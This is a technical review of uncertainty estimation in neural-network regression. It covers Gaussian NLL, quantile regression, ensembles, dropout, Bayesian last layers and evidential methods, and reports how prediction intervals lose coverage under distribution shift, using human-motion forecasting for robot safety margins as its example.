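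A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends on the differences between them. In the last region, all scores change at constant rates, so unless two rates are equal, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit and that class's probability approaches 1. With two classes and a gap that grows by one unit per unit of distance, confidence is 99.3% five units past the point where the scores are equal and 99.995% ten units past it. Ulmer and Cinà obtain the same result in *Know Your Limits* (2021), under mild conditions, when only one input feature grows and the others keep ordinary values.

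The counterpart for a forecaster with a predicted spread is a derivation from the same lemma, not a result in these papers. Many such networks output the logarithm of the variance, which keeps the variance positive. At distance t along a straight line, in the last region,

$$\mu(t) = a + bt, \qquad \log\sigma^2(t) = c + dt, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma(t) = e^{c/2}\,e^{dt/2}.$$

The constants differ from line to line. If d is positive, the spread grows exponentially and the prediction region soon becomes too large to be useful. If d is zero, the spread stays constant, and if d is negative, it shrinks exponentially towards zero. The error of the mean depends on the true movement, but it typically grows in proportion to t if the hand does not follow the straight-line trend of μ. Coverage then falls to zero when d is zero or negative.

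Training does not determine the sign of d. Suppose a hidden unit switches on only beyond all the training data. Its output is zero at every training point, so the weight that connects it to the log-variance receives no gradient from the data loss. Without a penalty on large weights, that weight keeps its random starting value. Two networks can therefore make identical forecasts on all the training data, and so have the same loss, even though just outside the data one predicts a growing spread and the other a vanishing one.

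If no such unit switches on, the log-variance continues the slope it had at the edge of the data. Suppose the predicted spread is 4 cm for reaches at 0.5 m/s and 2 cm at 1 m/s, perhaps because only practised workers in the recordings moved that fast. The network then predicts 0.5 cm for a hand moving at 2 m/s. A startled worker who jerks a hand back at that speed would get a quarter of the margin given to a practised worker moving at 1 m/s. Multiplying all the spreads by a constant chosen on held-out data changes c but not d, so the spread still shrinks with distance.

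Some networks compute the variance with the softplus function, log(1 + eᵍ), where g is the network's raw output. For large g, this is roughly g, so the variance grows only in proportion to distance from the training data, and the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that distance. If the mean error grows in proportion to distance, then quadrupling the distance quadruples the error but only doubles the predicted spread. The network therefore becomes overconfident far from the data even when its predicted spread is increasing.

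These statements all describe what happens sufficiently far from the training data, and nobody knows in advance how far that is. Hnds have limited speed and reach, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to bounded inputs. Whether outputs can grow without limit also depends on the architecture. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that layer normalisation, which rescales the internal signals for each input, keeps later outputs bounded, whereas batch normalisation may not. The common gated recurrent networks keep their internal state between −1 and 1, so a linear output layer on top of them is also bounded. Even when the output is bounded, the predicted spread can still be far too small.

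### Evidence that the spread can grow

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report a more reassuring pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, their networks' outputs tended towards a constant, close to the best single prediction possible without looking at the input. For a network trained with the Gaussian NLL, that prediction is the mean and variance of all training outcomes. If hand displacements over half a second have a standard deviation of 15 cm across all the recordings, the spread predicted by a network that behaved this way would rise from 2 cm on a familiar reach towards 15 cm on a very unfamiliar one.

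"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" reports that networks' outputs tend to move toward the best constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs, across eight image and text datasets with both natural and artificial shifts. In networks trained with the Gaussian NLL, the predicted variance rose when images of digits were rotated or noise was added to photographs. The paper's explanation is that weights in the later layers respond mainly to patterns that were common in training, so they pick up the signals from unfamiliar inputs only weakly. These signals shrink from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output, and those terms are close to the best constant prediction.

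This shows that networks do not always become overconfident on novel inputs, but it gives limited assurance that the margin around the hand will be wide enough. The experiments use high-dimensional inputs, whereas half a second of palm positions at 30 measurements a second is only 45 numbers. Kang and colleagues also report averages over whole test sets, and the average predicted variance can rise while the network remains overconfident on some inputs. They found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network. The spread of the constant prediction is also only as wide as that of the training outcomes. If the worker stumbles and the hand moves 50 cm, a spread of 15 cm is still too small.

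*Exactness at Inference* (2026) reconciles the two accounts by limiting the claim that outputs diverge to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. It also warns that a network which reverts to a constant may be more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling value is less likely to raise suspicion than an extreme one. For a safety margin, the danger depends on the predicted spread. Forecasting a hand in the middle of the bench is harmless if the region around the forecast covers the bench, but dangerous if only the mean has reverted and the region is too small.

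### Novel inputs that look familiar inside the network

A network can predict the same spread for an unfamiliar input as for a familiar one because its inner layers may not distinguish them. Let φ(x) be the features, the numbers that the inner layers compute from input x, and suppose the output layers calculate the prediction μ and its spread σ from φ(x) alone. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines feature collapse as the mapping of different inputs to identical features. If an unfamiliar input x has the same features as a familiar input x′, then μ(x) = μ(x′) and σ(x) = σ(x′), whatever function the output layers compute.

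For example, if the recordings include posture but every worker in them stands upright, posture does not help to predict the hand, and the network can discard it without raising the training loss. A kneeling worker whose wrist moves like a standing worker's then has the same features and the same small spread, though the hand is about to go somewhere else. Adding layers to the variance output would not help, because the features they receive no longer contain posture. A Bayesian last layer like the one in *CLAPS* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) would not help either, because the variance it adds is also a function of the features.

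If the later layers pick up only the familiar part of an input, as Kang and colleagues' mechanism implies, the width of the predicted region should depend on how strong that part is. A garbled recording contains little that these layers respond to, so the output drifts towards the constant and the region is wide. The kneeling worker's ordinary wrist movement produces a full-strength signal, so the output is an ordinary forecast with a region of the usual width. Kang and colleagues did not test this inference from their results, but it would mean that the predicted spread grows most readily for obviously strange inputs.

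Feature collapse may be a bigger problem for regression than for classification. A classifier whose scores change smoothly must be uncertain somewhere between inputs that it confidently assigns to different classes. Jordahn and colleagues show that if a two-class score changes by at most L per unit of distance, its size at a distance r from the decision boundary is at most Lr, so the classifier's confidence must stay close to 50% near the boundary. But a Gaussian forecaster has separate outputs for mean and spread, so its mean can change smoothly from 30 cm to 50 cm while its spread stays at 2 cm.

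The same freedom can leave the predicted spread too small in gaps inside the training range. Suppose the recordings contain slow reaches with a spread of 1 cm and fast ones with a spread of 3 cm, but none at intermediate speeds. If the log-variance is affine across the gap, the predicted spread halfway is the geometric mean of the two, 1.7 cm. It can't exceed 3 cm anywhere in the gap, no matter how wide the gap is or how badly the network forecasts the movements in it. ReLU networks can bend anywhere, so the network could predict a peak in the gap, but fitting the training points doesn't require one.

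Jordahn and colleagues present the effect of collapse on regression as a hypothesis, and their evidence for it is indirect. If one input determines the mean and another the spread, they argue, a network trained only on the mean may discard the second input. Such training resembles faithful regression, an existing method that prevents the spread from influencing the features. In their comparison, faithful regression gave a worse NLL than ordinary joint training on all ten molecular properties, even after rescaling, but not on house prices. They also kept trained networks fixed and predicted the variance from different layers. Intermediate layers mostly did better than the last one, which often generalised poorly, but in one large chemistry model the choice of layer made no difference.

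These comparisons, which mainly use test data of the same kind as the training data, show that features learned for predicting the mean can lack information needed to predict the spread. How often this makes a motion forecaster miss a new movement is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the sensors record. If the system receives only palm positions, its input contains no direct record of posture, so the data from the kneeling worker may already resemble the training data before the network processes it.

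### Which of these faults does quantile regression share?

Quantile regression does without the Gaussian assumption. The network directly outputs, say, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the outcome, and the interval between them is the 95% prediction region. For a quantile q at level τ, the training loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

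For the 97.5% quantile, the loss for an outcome above the estimate q is 39 times the loss for one the same distance below it. Training therefore raises q until only 2.5% of training outcomes lie above it.

A sufficiently flexible network can reduce the quantile loss to zero at every level by passing through every training outcome, so the upper and lower quantiles coincide at each training point. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) proves that, in a linear model with symmetric noise and sufficiently more coefficients than training cases, gradient descent converges to the same interpolating function whatever the level, and about half of new outcomes fall below it. This happens even when the function is meant to be the 97.5% quantile. Both ends of a nominal 95% interval would converge to this function, leaving an interval of zero width. Quantile regression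 can therefore learn too small a spread from training errors, just as the NLL can, although its loss stops at zero instead of falling without limit like the Gaussian loss.

The pinball loss does not have the 1/σ² problem. Its gradient with respect to the predicted quantile q is −τ when the outcome is above q and 1 − τ when it is below, so the gradient's size does not depend on how large the error is or how wide the interval is. A badly fitted point therefore keeps its influence on training as the rest of the data fit better.

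Far from the data, both quantiles predicted by a ReLU network are affine functions of distance, and so is the width of the interval between them. Training again does not determine the slope, so the width may grow, stay constant or shrink. It changes linearly, whereas the spread of a network with a log-variance output changes exponentially. If the interval shrinks, its width reaches zero at a finite distance, beyond which the lower quantile lies above the upper one and the interval is empty. Some designs prevent this by making the network output a lower quantile and a positive width, but the width can still approach zero.

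Feature collapse affects predicted quantiles the same way it affects a predicted mean and spread, because the network would compute either from the same features. If a kneeling worker's features match those of a standing worker, the network returns the interval it would predict for the standing worker.

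## Do ensembles and Bayesian methods add the missing spread?

A single network's forecast doesn't show whether other networks that fit the training data equally well would forecast something different. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayesian last layers and evidential regression all try to estimate this disagreement and add it, as an epistemic term, to the spread learned from training errors. The term often grows on unfamiliar inputs, but its size there depends on choices that can't be checked against the training data. It also doesn't include errors that all the plausible networks share.

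### Disagreement between networks

To build a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017, an engineer trains M networks on the same data. Each starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order. For a new input, member m outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m², and the combined forecast follows from the law of total variance:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mu_m, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2.$$

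The last, epistemic term should be small on familiar inputs, because training has moved every member's predictions towards the same outcomes. It can grow on unfamiliar inputs, because weights that training left at their random starting values make the members' predictions differ.

The estimate of epistemic spread is also noisy in a small ensemble. If the members' forecasts vary like draws from a Gaussian, the estimate from three members is less than half the true spread 31% of the time. This falls to 13% with five members and about 2% with ten.

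Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, gets many forecasts from one network. Dropout randomly switches off hidden units during training. Engineers usually turn it off afterward, but here they leave it on and run the same input through the network many times, each time with a different random subset of units. The variance of the predicted means across these runs is the epistemic term. This assumes that the random subsets resemble a sample of the weight settings that fit the data.

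A simple case shows how strong that assumption is. Suppose dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, and unit i contributes cᵢ to the forecast. With the usual rescaling of the remaining units, the variance between passes is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2.$$

If 100 units contribute 0.3 cm each to a forecast of 30 cm, the epistemic spread is 1 cm at p = 10% and 3 cm at p = 50%. The engineer chooses p, and the formula doesn't include the number of training cases. Ten times as many training cases would therefore leave the spread unchanged unless they also changed the weights, even though more data is supposed to reduce epistemic uncertainty.

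### An error that every member makes

Suppose five networks forecast a position along one axis as 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10, each with a spread of 0.1, and the true position is 2.0. The average variance is 0.01 and the variance of the means is 0.005, so the combined spread is √0.015, or about 0.12. The true position is about eight spreads from the ensemble's mean. The ensemble's 95% interval runs from 0.76 to 1.24, which is only 22% wider than a single member's.

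The members' average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-y)^2 = (\bar\mu-y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2,$$

which here is 1.005 = 1.000 + 0.005. Disagreement measures only the last part, half a percent of the total. Training 50 networks instead of five would estimate the 0.005 more precisely and leave the 1.000 as it was. Disagreement is a good guide to the error only when the members' forecasts scatter around the truth.

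Ensemble members may well agree with each other because they were trained on the same recordings. If every recorded worker stood upright, all five networks may continue the kneeling worker's reach as though the worker were standing. Kang and colleagues observed that networks tend to revert to a constant, which could also make members agree if they revert to the same one. The spread would then have to come from each member's variance output.

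Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give a general form of this objection. They divide a trained network's error into noise, bias and variance, where the bias is what remains after averaging over all the training sets and random starts one might have used. Methods that measure disagreement leave out the bias. It is counted as aleatoric uncertainty instead, because a network that learns its variance from its errors can't separate systematic error from noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 cm and the mean forecast is 3 cm off, the learned spread is about 3.6 cm, all of it labelled aleatoric. In their test on a synthetic curve, a deep ensemble's aleatoric estimate was too large and its epistemic estimate stayed low where the curve was hard to fit and almost free of noise.

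This mislabelling is often harmless for a safety margin, because the planner uses the total spread, and 3.6 cm is the right total. But the variance output can account for a systematic error only if the error showed up in training cases. When the worker kneels for the first time and every member makes the same mistake, neither term reflects it.

Ensembles also miss part of the variance. Let D stand for the training set and γ for the random choices in training. Then

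$$\mathrm{Var}_{D,\gamma}(\hat y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat y\mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat y\mid x]\big).$$

An ordinary deep ensemble estimates only the first term, because all its members learn from one data set. The second term describes how the forecast would change if the engineer had recorded a different group of workers. To measure both, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 synthetic data sets and trained ten networks on each. A ten-member ensemble underestimated the resulting variance, as did every other method they tried, including bootstrap ensembles, whose members each learn from a random resample of the data. The researchers recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately. Such estimates are of limited use for planning, which requires an upper bound on how far the hand might move.

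*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* makes a different complaint about the averaging itself.

The 2025 position paper argues that averaging merges different forecasts into a single distribution, which can't express ignorance, and proposes keeping a set of distributions instead. In the example above, the five members' separate 95% intervals together cover 0.70 to 1.30. That range is wider than the ensemble's interval, but a set built from the same networks still falls far short of 2.0.

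Using ensemble members that differ more helps only partly. In *Entropy-Based Uncertainty Modeling for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024) tested three-member ensembles on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. On ordinary test data, the correlation between the epistemic term and the forecast error ranged from 0.21 to 0.28 across ensembles, so the term accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in error. They then deleted lane information or parts of the past trajectories to imitate sensor faults. For an ensemble of three different architectures, the epistemic term rose clearly, and its median exceeded the upper quartile on the original data in all but one of the manipulated sets. But the correlation between total uncertainty and error mostly fell.

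The mixed ensemble did best overall, as one would expect if networks of the same design tend to make the same mistakes. But its three members were trained on the same recordings, so it offers no protection against a gap in the data.

### Less disagreement in larger networks

Averaging K independent forecasts divides the variance by K. If each member of an ensemble is itself the average of 64 independent networks, the standard deviation across members is therefore one eighth of what it would be with single networks. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) demonstrates this with a curve fitted to four points, where the epistemic uncertainty shrank even far from the data. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like such an average, because each layer adds up the signals of many units. Ensembles of wide networks would then show little epistemic uncertainty.

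Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits. As the networks became wider, their accuracy barely changed but their disagreement fell, including on pictures of clothing and house numbers. Disagreement was still higher on these unfamiliar images than on digits, and the ensembles became slightly better at separating clothing from digits. A warning system needs only that difference, since an engineer can lower its threshold, but a safety margin based on the amount of disagreement would shrink with it.

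In support of his explanation, Kirsch split one wide network into ten overlapping parts and recovered most of the disagreement of ten separately trained networks. He cautions that this doesn't prove that hidden averaging causes the collapse. A less troubling possibility is that wide networks really do vary less from one training run to the next, and the ensemble measures this correctly. The members would then share most of the error that remains on a novel input. Either way, the epistemic term adds little to the margin. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and many motion forecasters are much smaller.

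### Weights that the data leave open

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its weights, and uses Bayes' rule to update it on the training data. The forecast is an average over the updated distribution, called the posterior. Calculating this exactly is infeasible for neural networks, and ensembles and dropout are often described as approximations that take little computation. One might expect a closer approximation to work better on unfamiliar inputs.

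Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found, in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, that Bayesian averaging can make predictions less accurate under shift. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approximates the posterior closely but requires a lot of computation. On ordinary test images, the Bayesian average was over five percentage points more accurate than a single conventionally trained network. On heavily pixelated images, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

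The explanation is that some weights have no effect on the training data. In pictures of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The weights attached to them multiply zero, so the data provide no information about these weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If a corner pixel lights up in use, each sampled network multiplies it by a different random weight and the forecasts scatter. Conventional training with a penalty on large weights drives these weights to zero, so the lit pixel has no effect.

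The scatter may be an advantage for a safety margin. Suppose the hand forecaster also has an input for how far the worker's head has dropped below standing height, and it is zero in every recording. With a weight penalty, every member of a deep ensemble learns a weight near zero on this input. When the worker kneels, the members' forecasts agree on the reach of a standing worker. Forecasts from the networks in a Bayesian average would differ, which would widen the region. Their mean might well be worse, but the arm would keep a greater distance.

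Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy, not coverage, so their results don't show whether the extra spread would be the right size. They also propose a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions absent from the training data. This prior improved accuracy under shift, but by the same reasoning it would reduce the scatter that widens the region, which may be a poor tradeoff when the new signal matters.

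### SPARC: a Bayesian last layer for human motion

A Bayesian last layer restricts this treatment to the final linear step of the network, where the calculation has an exact solution. Earlier layers stay fixed, so a forecast needs only one pass. SPARC, the method of Hossain and colleagues, applies the idea to whole-body motion. Its network turns the observed movement into a vector of features φ_t(x) for each future step t, and the mean forecast is a weighted sum of those features, μ_t = B_tᵀφ_t(x). SPARC treats the weights B_t as uncertain and computes

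$$\kappa_t(x) = 1 + \phi_t(x)^\top\Lambda_t^{-1}\phi_t(x), \qquad \Lambda_t = \lambda_0 I + \sum_i \phi_t(x_i)\,\phi_t(x_i)^\top.$$

The sum runs over the training movements, and λ₀ sets the strength of the prior. The matrix Λ measures how much of the training data lies along each direction in feature space. The quantity added to 1, which statisticians call the leverage, is small in directions with plenty of training data and large in directions with little.

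For example, suppose there are two features and Λ is a diagonal matrix with entries 1,000 and 10. A movement with features (1, 3) has κ = 1 + 1/1,000 + 9/10 = 1.901. The covariance grows by that factor and the region's width by its square root, so the region becomes 38% wider. If a novel movement instead has features (1, 0), κ is 1.001 and the region widens by 0.05%. The method therefore fails under feature collapse, and Hossain and colleagues caution that κ does not detect all unfamiliar inputs.

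#### Scaling without changing the shape

Errors in human motion are correlated. If a forecast puts the elbow too far to the left, it probably does the same to the wrist, and an error at one time step usually continues into the next. SPARC's covariance head, a set of additional outputs, predicts these correlations from a temporal covariance matrix and a graph of the skeleton. Hossain and colleagues prove that uncertainty in the last layer multiplies this structured covariance Σ by κ and leaves its correlations unchanged:

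$$y_t \mid x \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_t,\ \kappa_t(x)\,\Sigma_t\big).$$

The proof starts from the prior, which gives the weights the same covariance Σ across output coordinates as the noise. After the update on the training data, the covariance of the weights, stacked into one vector, is Σ ⊗ Λ⁻¹, which keeps the output and feature parts as separate factors. The covariance of B_tᵀφ_t is then (φ_tᵀΛ_t⁻¹φ_t)Σ_t, and adding the noise covariance Σ_t gives κ_tΣ_t. Since κ_t multiplies every entry of the matrix, it cancels out of every correlation.

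The result follows from SPARC's choice of prior, which assumes that novel errors have the same shape as familiar ones. Suppose the errors of ordinary reaches have a standard deviation of 4 cm forwards and 1 cm sideways. With κ = 1.901 these become 5.5 and 1.4 cm, so a stumbling worker's hand that goes 5 cm to the side is still well outside the region. The algebra also requires all training cases to share one Σ, apart from differences in scale, which one would have to weight. SPARC's network predicts a different Σ for each input, so in practice the formula is an approximation.

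#### How much can κ widen a region?

At each time step, the leverages of all training movements add up to at most P, the number of features. In SPARC, P is three times the number of joints, plus one, or 61 for a skeleton of 20 joints. With 10,000 training movements, the average leverage is therefore at most 0.0061, and κ widens a typical region by no more than about 0.3%. A movement in a typical direction would need features about 13 times their usual size to widen the region by 40%. Large increases therefore come mainly from directions that barely appear in the training data.

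In a direction absent from the training data, the width depends only on λ₀. Suppose the second feature in the example was zero in every training movement, and a new movement has features (1, 1). The region widens by 5% if λ₀ = 10, but more than triples in width if λ₀ = 0.1. The same dependence on the prior hurt the accuracy of Izmailov and colleagues' networks. SPARC sets λ₀ using held-out training windows, short excerpts of the same kind of motion, which may contain no movement that would show which value is right.

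SPARC can then pull κ at each time step towards an average over the forecast and raise it to a tunable power. For its tubes, it adds a separate factor for each joint, computed from only four features. Conformal calibration then cancels any increase common to all movements, so κ affects the final tubes only through its differences between movements.

#### What the tests measured

Hossain and colleagues compared 18 forecasters on nine combinations of dataset and test protocol. The table gives average ranks (1 is best) for SPARC and three of its competitors. MeanFT is a fine-tuned network that outputs only a mean, and Bridge-CQR combines quantile regression with conformal calibration.

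| Forecaster | Mean error (MPJPE) | NLL | Width of calibrated tubes | MPJPE and NLL combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 4.39 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.69 |
| MeanFT | 2.22 | 6.11 | none | 4.17 |
| Bridge-CQR | 4.61 | 3.00 | 9.11 | 3.81 |
| Deep ensemble | 8.22 | 5.56 | 5.39 | 6.89 |

SPARC had the best NLL in all nine comparisons. Some of the baselines were weak on this measure, because forecasters that don't predict a spread received a fixed one of 1.7 cm for every joint, time step and movement. The deep ensemble is a more relevant baseline, but its mean forecasts were also less accurate than SPARC's, and NLL depends on both the mean and the spread.

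The ranking also doesn't show that κ was responsible. In a comparison of SPARC's components, a basic version that already used κ had an average combined rank of 5.28 among the variants. Adding the structured covariance improved this to 3.94, and adding the skeleton graph improved it to 2.47. Hossain and colleagues attribute the main gains to these two parts. The default version had a combined rank of 3.17, which is worse than 2.47, but it produced narrower calibrated tubes.

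The most direct evidence for κ comes from Human3.6M. The tenth of windows with the highest κ had 1.79 times the average error, and removing them reduced the average error by about 9%. So κ helps identify where forecasts fail, but these results don't show whether it widens the region enough. To increase the spread 1.79 times on its own, κ would have to be 3.2 times as large as usual, and ranking windows by κ doesn't show how large it is.

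The coverage results can't settle this either. Hossain and colleagues shuffled the official evaluation windows, used the first 512 for calibration and tested on the next 1,024. Calibration and test cases therefore came from one pool, and neighbouring excerpts of the same recording could end up in both sets. With such a split, conformal calibration brings average coverage close to 95% even if κ is useless. The test confirms that the calibration step works on familiar motion, but it doesn't measure coverage under shift. Hossain and colleagues limit the guarantee to exchangeable data.

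### Evidential regression

Evidential regression also needs only one pass, but the network learns to output the epistemic term directly. In the version of Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, it outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances. The mean forecast is γ, and

$$\text{aleatoric variance} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic variance} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

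One can read ν as the number of imaginary measurements supporting the mean. With ν = 4, the epistemic spread is half the aleatoric spread. The training loss adds a penalty to the negative log-likelihood of the outcome under a Student t-distribution, which results from averaging over the possible means and variances. The penalty, λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), lowers the predicted evidence where the forecast is wrong. Amini and colleagues found that the method is overconfident without the penalty and predicts too much spread if λ is too large.

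The model was trained on a cubic curve between −4 and 4, and its epistemic term grew as intended in tests out to ±6. On nine standard regression datasets, its NLL was the best, or statistically tied with the best, of three methods, and it ran about three to four times as fast as dropout or an ensemble of five. These datasets mostly test performance on familiar data.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, show that the likelihood doesn't determine how the spread divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The t-distribution depends on β and ν only through the product β(1 + 1/ν). With α = 2, the values β = 1.8 and ν = 9 give an aleatoric variance of 1.8 and an epistemic variance of 0.2, while β = 0.2 and ν = 1/9 swap the two variances. Both pairs give the same t-distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

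Only the penalty distinguishes them, and it pushes ν down faster where errors are larger. Errors early in training therefore largely determine the final ν, and the epistemic term mostly reflects how slowly the network learned each part of the curve. In one test the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, but the aleatoric formula gave at most about 0.7. The t-distribution's overall width was about right, so the epistemic term included most of the noise. Meinert and colleagues conclude that the method is a heuristic whose epistemic values are meaningful only relative to each other. They propose using the width of the t-distribution as the aleatoric spread and 1/√ν as a relative measure of epistemic uncertainty.

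A planner that uses only the total spread can tolerate a wrong division of it on familiar inputs. On novel inputs the total is unreliable too, because the training data don't constrain ν and β there any more than they constrain an ordinary network's log-variance. The growth in spread outside the cubic curve's training range is encouraging, but the loss doesn't ensure it.

### Tying the evidence to the data

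A later form of evidential learning removes some of this freedom by making the evidence depend on how many training cases had similar features. Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, applied it to nuScenes, where their network assigns probabilities to 64 preset paths for a vehicle. The evidence for path c is

$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\, r(z\mid c),$$

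where N_c is the number of training cases that followed the path and r is the estimated density of those cases at the features z. Because the density must integrate to one, it can't be high everywhere. Far from all training cases it approaches zero, every α_c returns to 1, and all 64 paths become equally likely. The network also has to reconstruct its inputs from its inner layers, which discourages it from discarding information that would mark an input as new.

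In one experiment, Itkina and Kochenderfer trained forecasters on slow vehicles and tested them on faster ones. In another, they trained on roads in Singapore and tested on scenes with roundabouts in Boston. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the probability a forecaster assigns to its predictions and how often those predictions are correct.

| Forecaster | Slow vehicles (familiar) | Fast vehicles (new) | Singapore (familiar) | Boston roundabouts (new) |
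|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.021 | 0.339 | 0.056 | 0.200 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.045 | 0.317 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.056 | 0.280 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| Density-based evidential method | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0.113 | 0.102 |

On fast vehicles, the ensembles were almost as badly calibrated as the single network, while the density-based method's calibration hardly changed, mainly because its confidence fell. On the Brier score, which measures the error of the stated probabilities, a forecaster that gave all 64 paths equal probability would score just under 1. The density-based method scored 0.96 and the ensembles 1.00 and 1.01, so none of them predicted much better than an even guess. Low confidence is still useful for setting a safety margin, because it gives the planner a reason to keep clear of all the paths.

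The method was slightly less accurate on familiar cases. For slow vehicles, its error at the end of a six-second forecast was 10.2 m, compared with 9.3 m for the ensembles. On the Boston roads, the ensemble of ten was also slightly better calibrated. The shift there was less clear-cut because the roundabout label applied to whole scenes, including some test cases on straight roads.

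## How far does coverage fall when the data shift?

Measuring coverage under shift requires test data that differ from the training data in a known way, with the true outcome recorded for every case. Several groups outside motion forecasting have built such tests. Nominal 90% and 95% intervals mostly reach their stated coverage on familiar data, but on shifted data they typically contain the true outcome in 40% to 85% of cases.

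Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, set the pattern for these tests by evaluating classifiers of images, text and advertisement clicks on increasingly altered data. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to shifted data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a single network's expected calibration error exceeded 0.29 in the worst quarter of the distorted test sets. Rescaling its confidence by one constant chosen on held-out data lowered that figure to 0.18, and using an ensemble of ten networks lowered it to 0.11. On the advertisement data, the same kind of rescaling made the network's probabilities worse.

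The two methods that treat only the last layer as uncertain did not improve calibration on the distorted CIFAR-10 photographs. Their median calibration errors were 0.135 and 0.136, compared with 0.127 for the plain network. SPARC may have the same problem, although it calculates the uncertainty of its last layer exactly, while these methods approximated it.

### Prediction intervals for images

Gustafsson and colleagues asked the same question about regression. For each of their eight datasets, a network predicts one number, such as the volume of a heart chamber, from a small image. Two datasets are synthetic and six are real. Two extra variants of each synthetic dataset bring the total to 12 tests.

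Five of their ten methods give an interval for every image:

- a network with conformal intervals of constant width
- an ensemble whose intervals come from disagreement alone
- a single Gaussian network
- an ensemble of five Gaussian networks
- quantile regression

The other five methods add a rule for declining to answer.

Before testing, Gustafsson and colleagues adjusted every method's intervals on validation images, which came from the same source as the training images. For an interval from L to U and a true outcome y, they computed

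$$E = \max(L-y,\; y-U),$$

which is the distance by which the outcome lies outside the interval, or a negative number if it lies inside. They then moved both ends of every interval outwards by the 90% quantile of E. This brings coverage on the validation images to exactly 90%, so it removes the shortfall that comes from learning the spread from training errors. Any large loss of coverage on the test images must then come from a difference between the two sets of images.

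| Prediction task | Difference between training and test images | Gaussian network | Gaussian ensemble | Range of all five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count | none | 90% | 90% | 90–91% |
| Cell count, tails | trained on 50–150 cells, tested on 1–200 | 54% | 59% | 50–59% |
| Cell count, gap | no training images with 50–150 cells | 66% | 71% | 64–71% |
| Chair angle | none | 90% | 91% | 90–91% |
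| Chair angle, tails | trained on 15–75°, tested on 0–90° | 62% | 62% | 61–66% |
| Chair angle, gap | no training images at 30–60° | 69% | 73% | 66–75% |
| Regional wealth | different African countries | 84% | 87% | 82–87% |
| Brain tumour size | different scans, split at random | 87% | 87% | 87–89% |
| Heart volume | trained on contracted hearts, tested on filled ones | 73% | 80% | 60–80% |
| Skin lesion size | trained in Austria, tested in Australia | 80% | 82% | 71–82% |
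| Area of cell nuclei | different hospitals and staining | 59% | 55% | 55–84% |
| Area of buildings | trained on two US cities, tested on rural Austria | 70% | 81% | 64–81% |

All five methods were close to 90% on the two tests without a shift, and none reached 90% on any real dataset. The brain scans came closest, as one would expect from a random split. (Their small shortfall may be partly chance, because many of the validation images are neighbouring slices of the same scan and so provide less evidence than their number suggests.)

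The overall synthetic results understate the drop in coverage, because many of the test images are similar to those used in training. For chair angles, the training range of 15–75° covers two thirds of the test range of 0–90°. If the test angles are evenly spread and coverage within the training range stays at 90%, those familiar images contribute 60 percentage points to overall coverage. Overall coverage was 61% to 66%, so the intervals contained the true angle for only about 4% to 18% of the unfamiliar images. The same calculation gives 10% to 28% for cell counts beyond the training range. Inside a gap in the training values, it gives 18% to 45% for chair angles and 38% to 52% for cell counts. Coverage was therefore higher inside the gap than beyond the training range, but it was poor in both cases.

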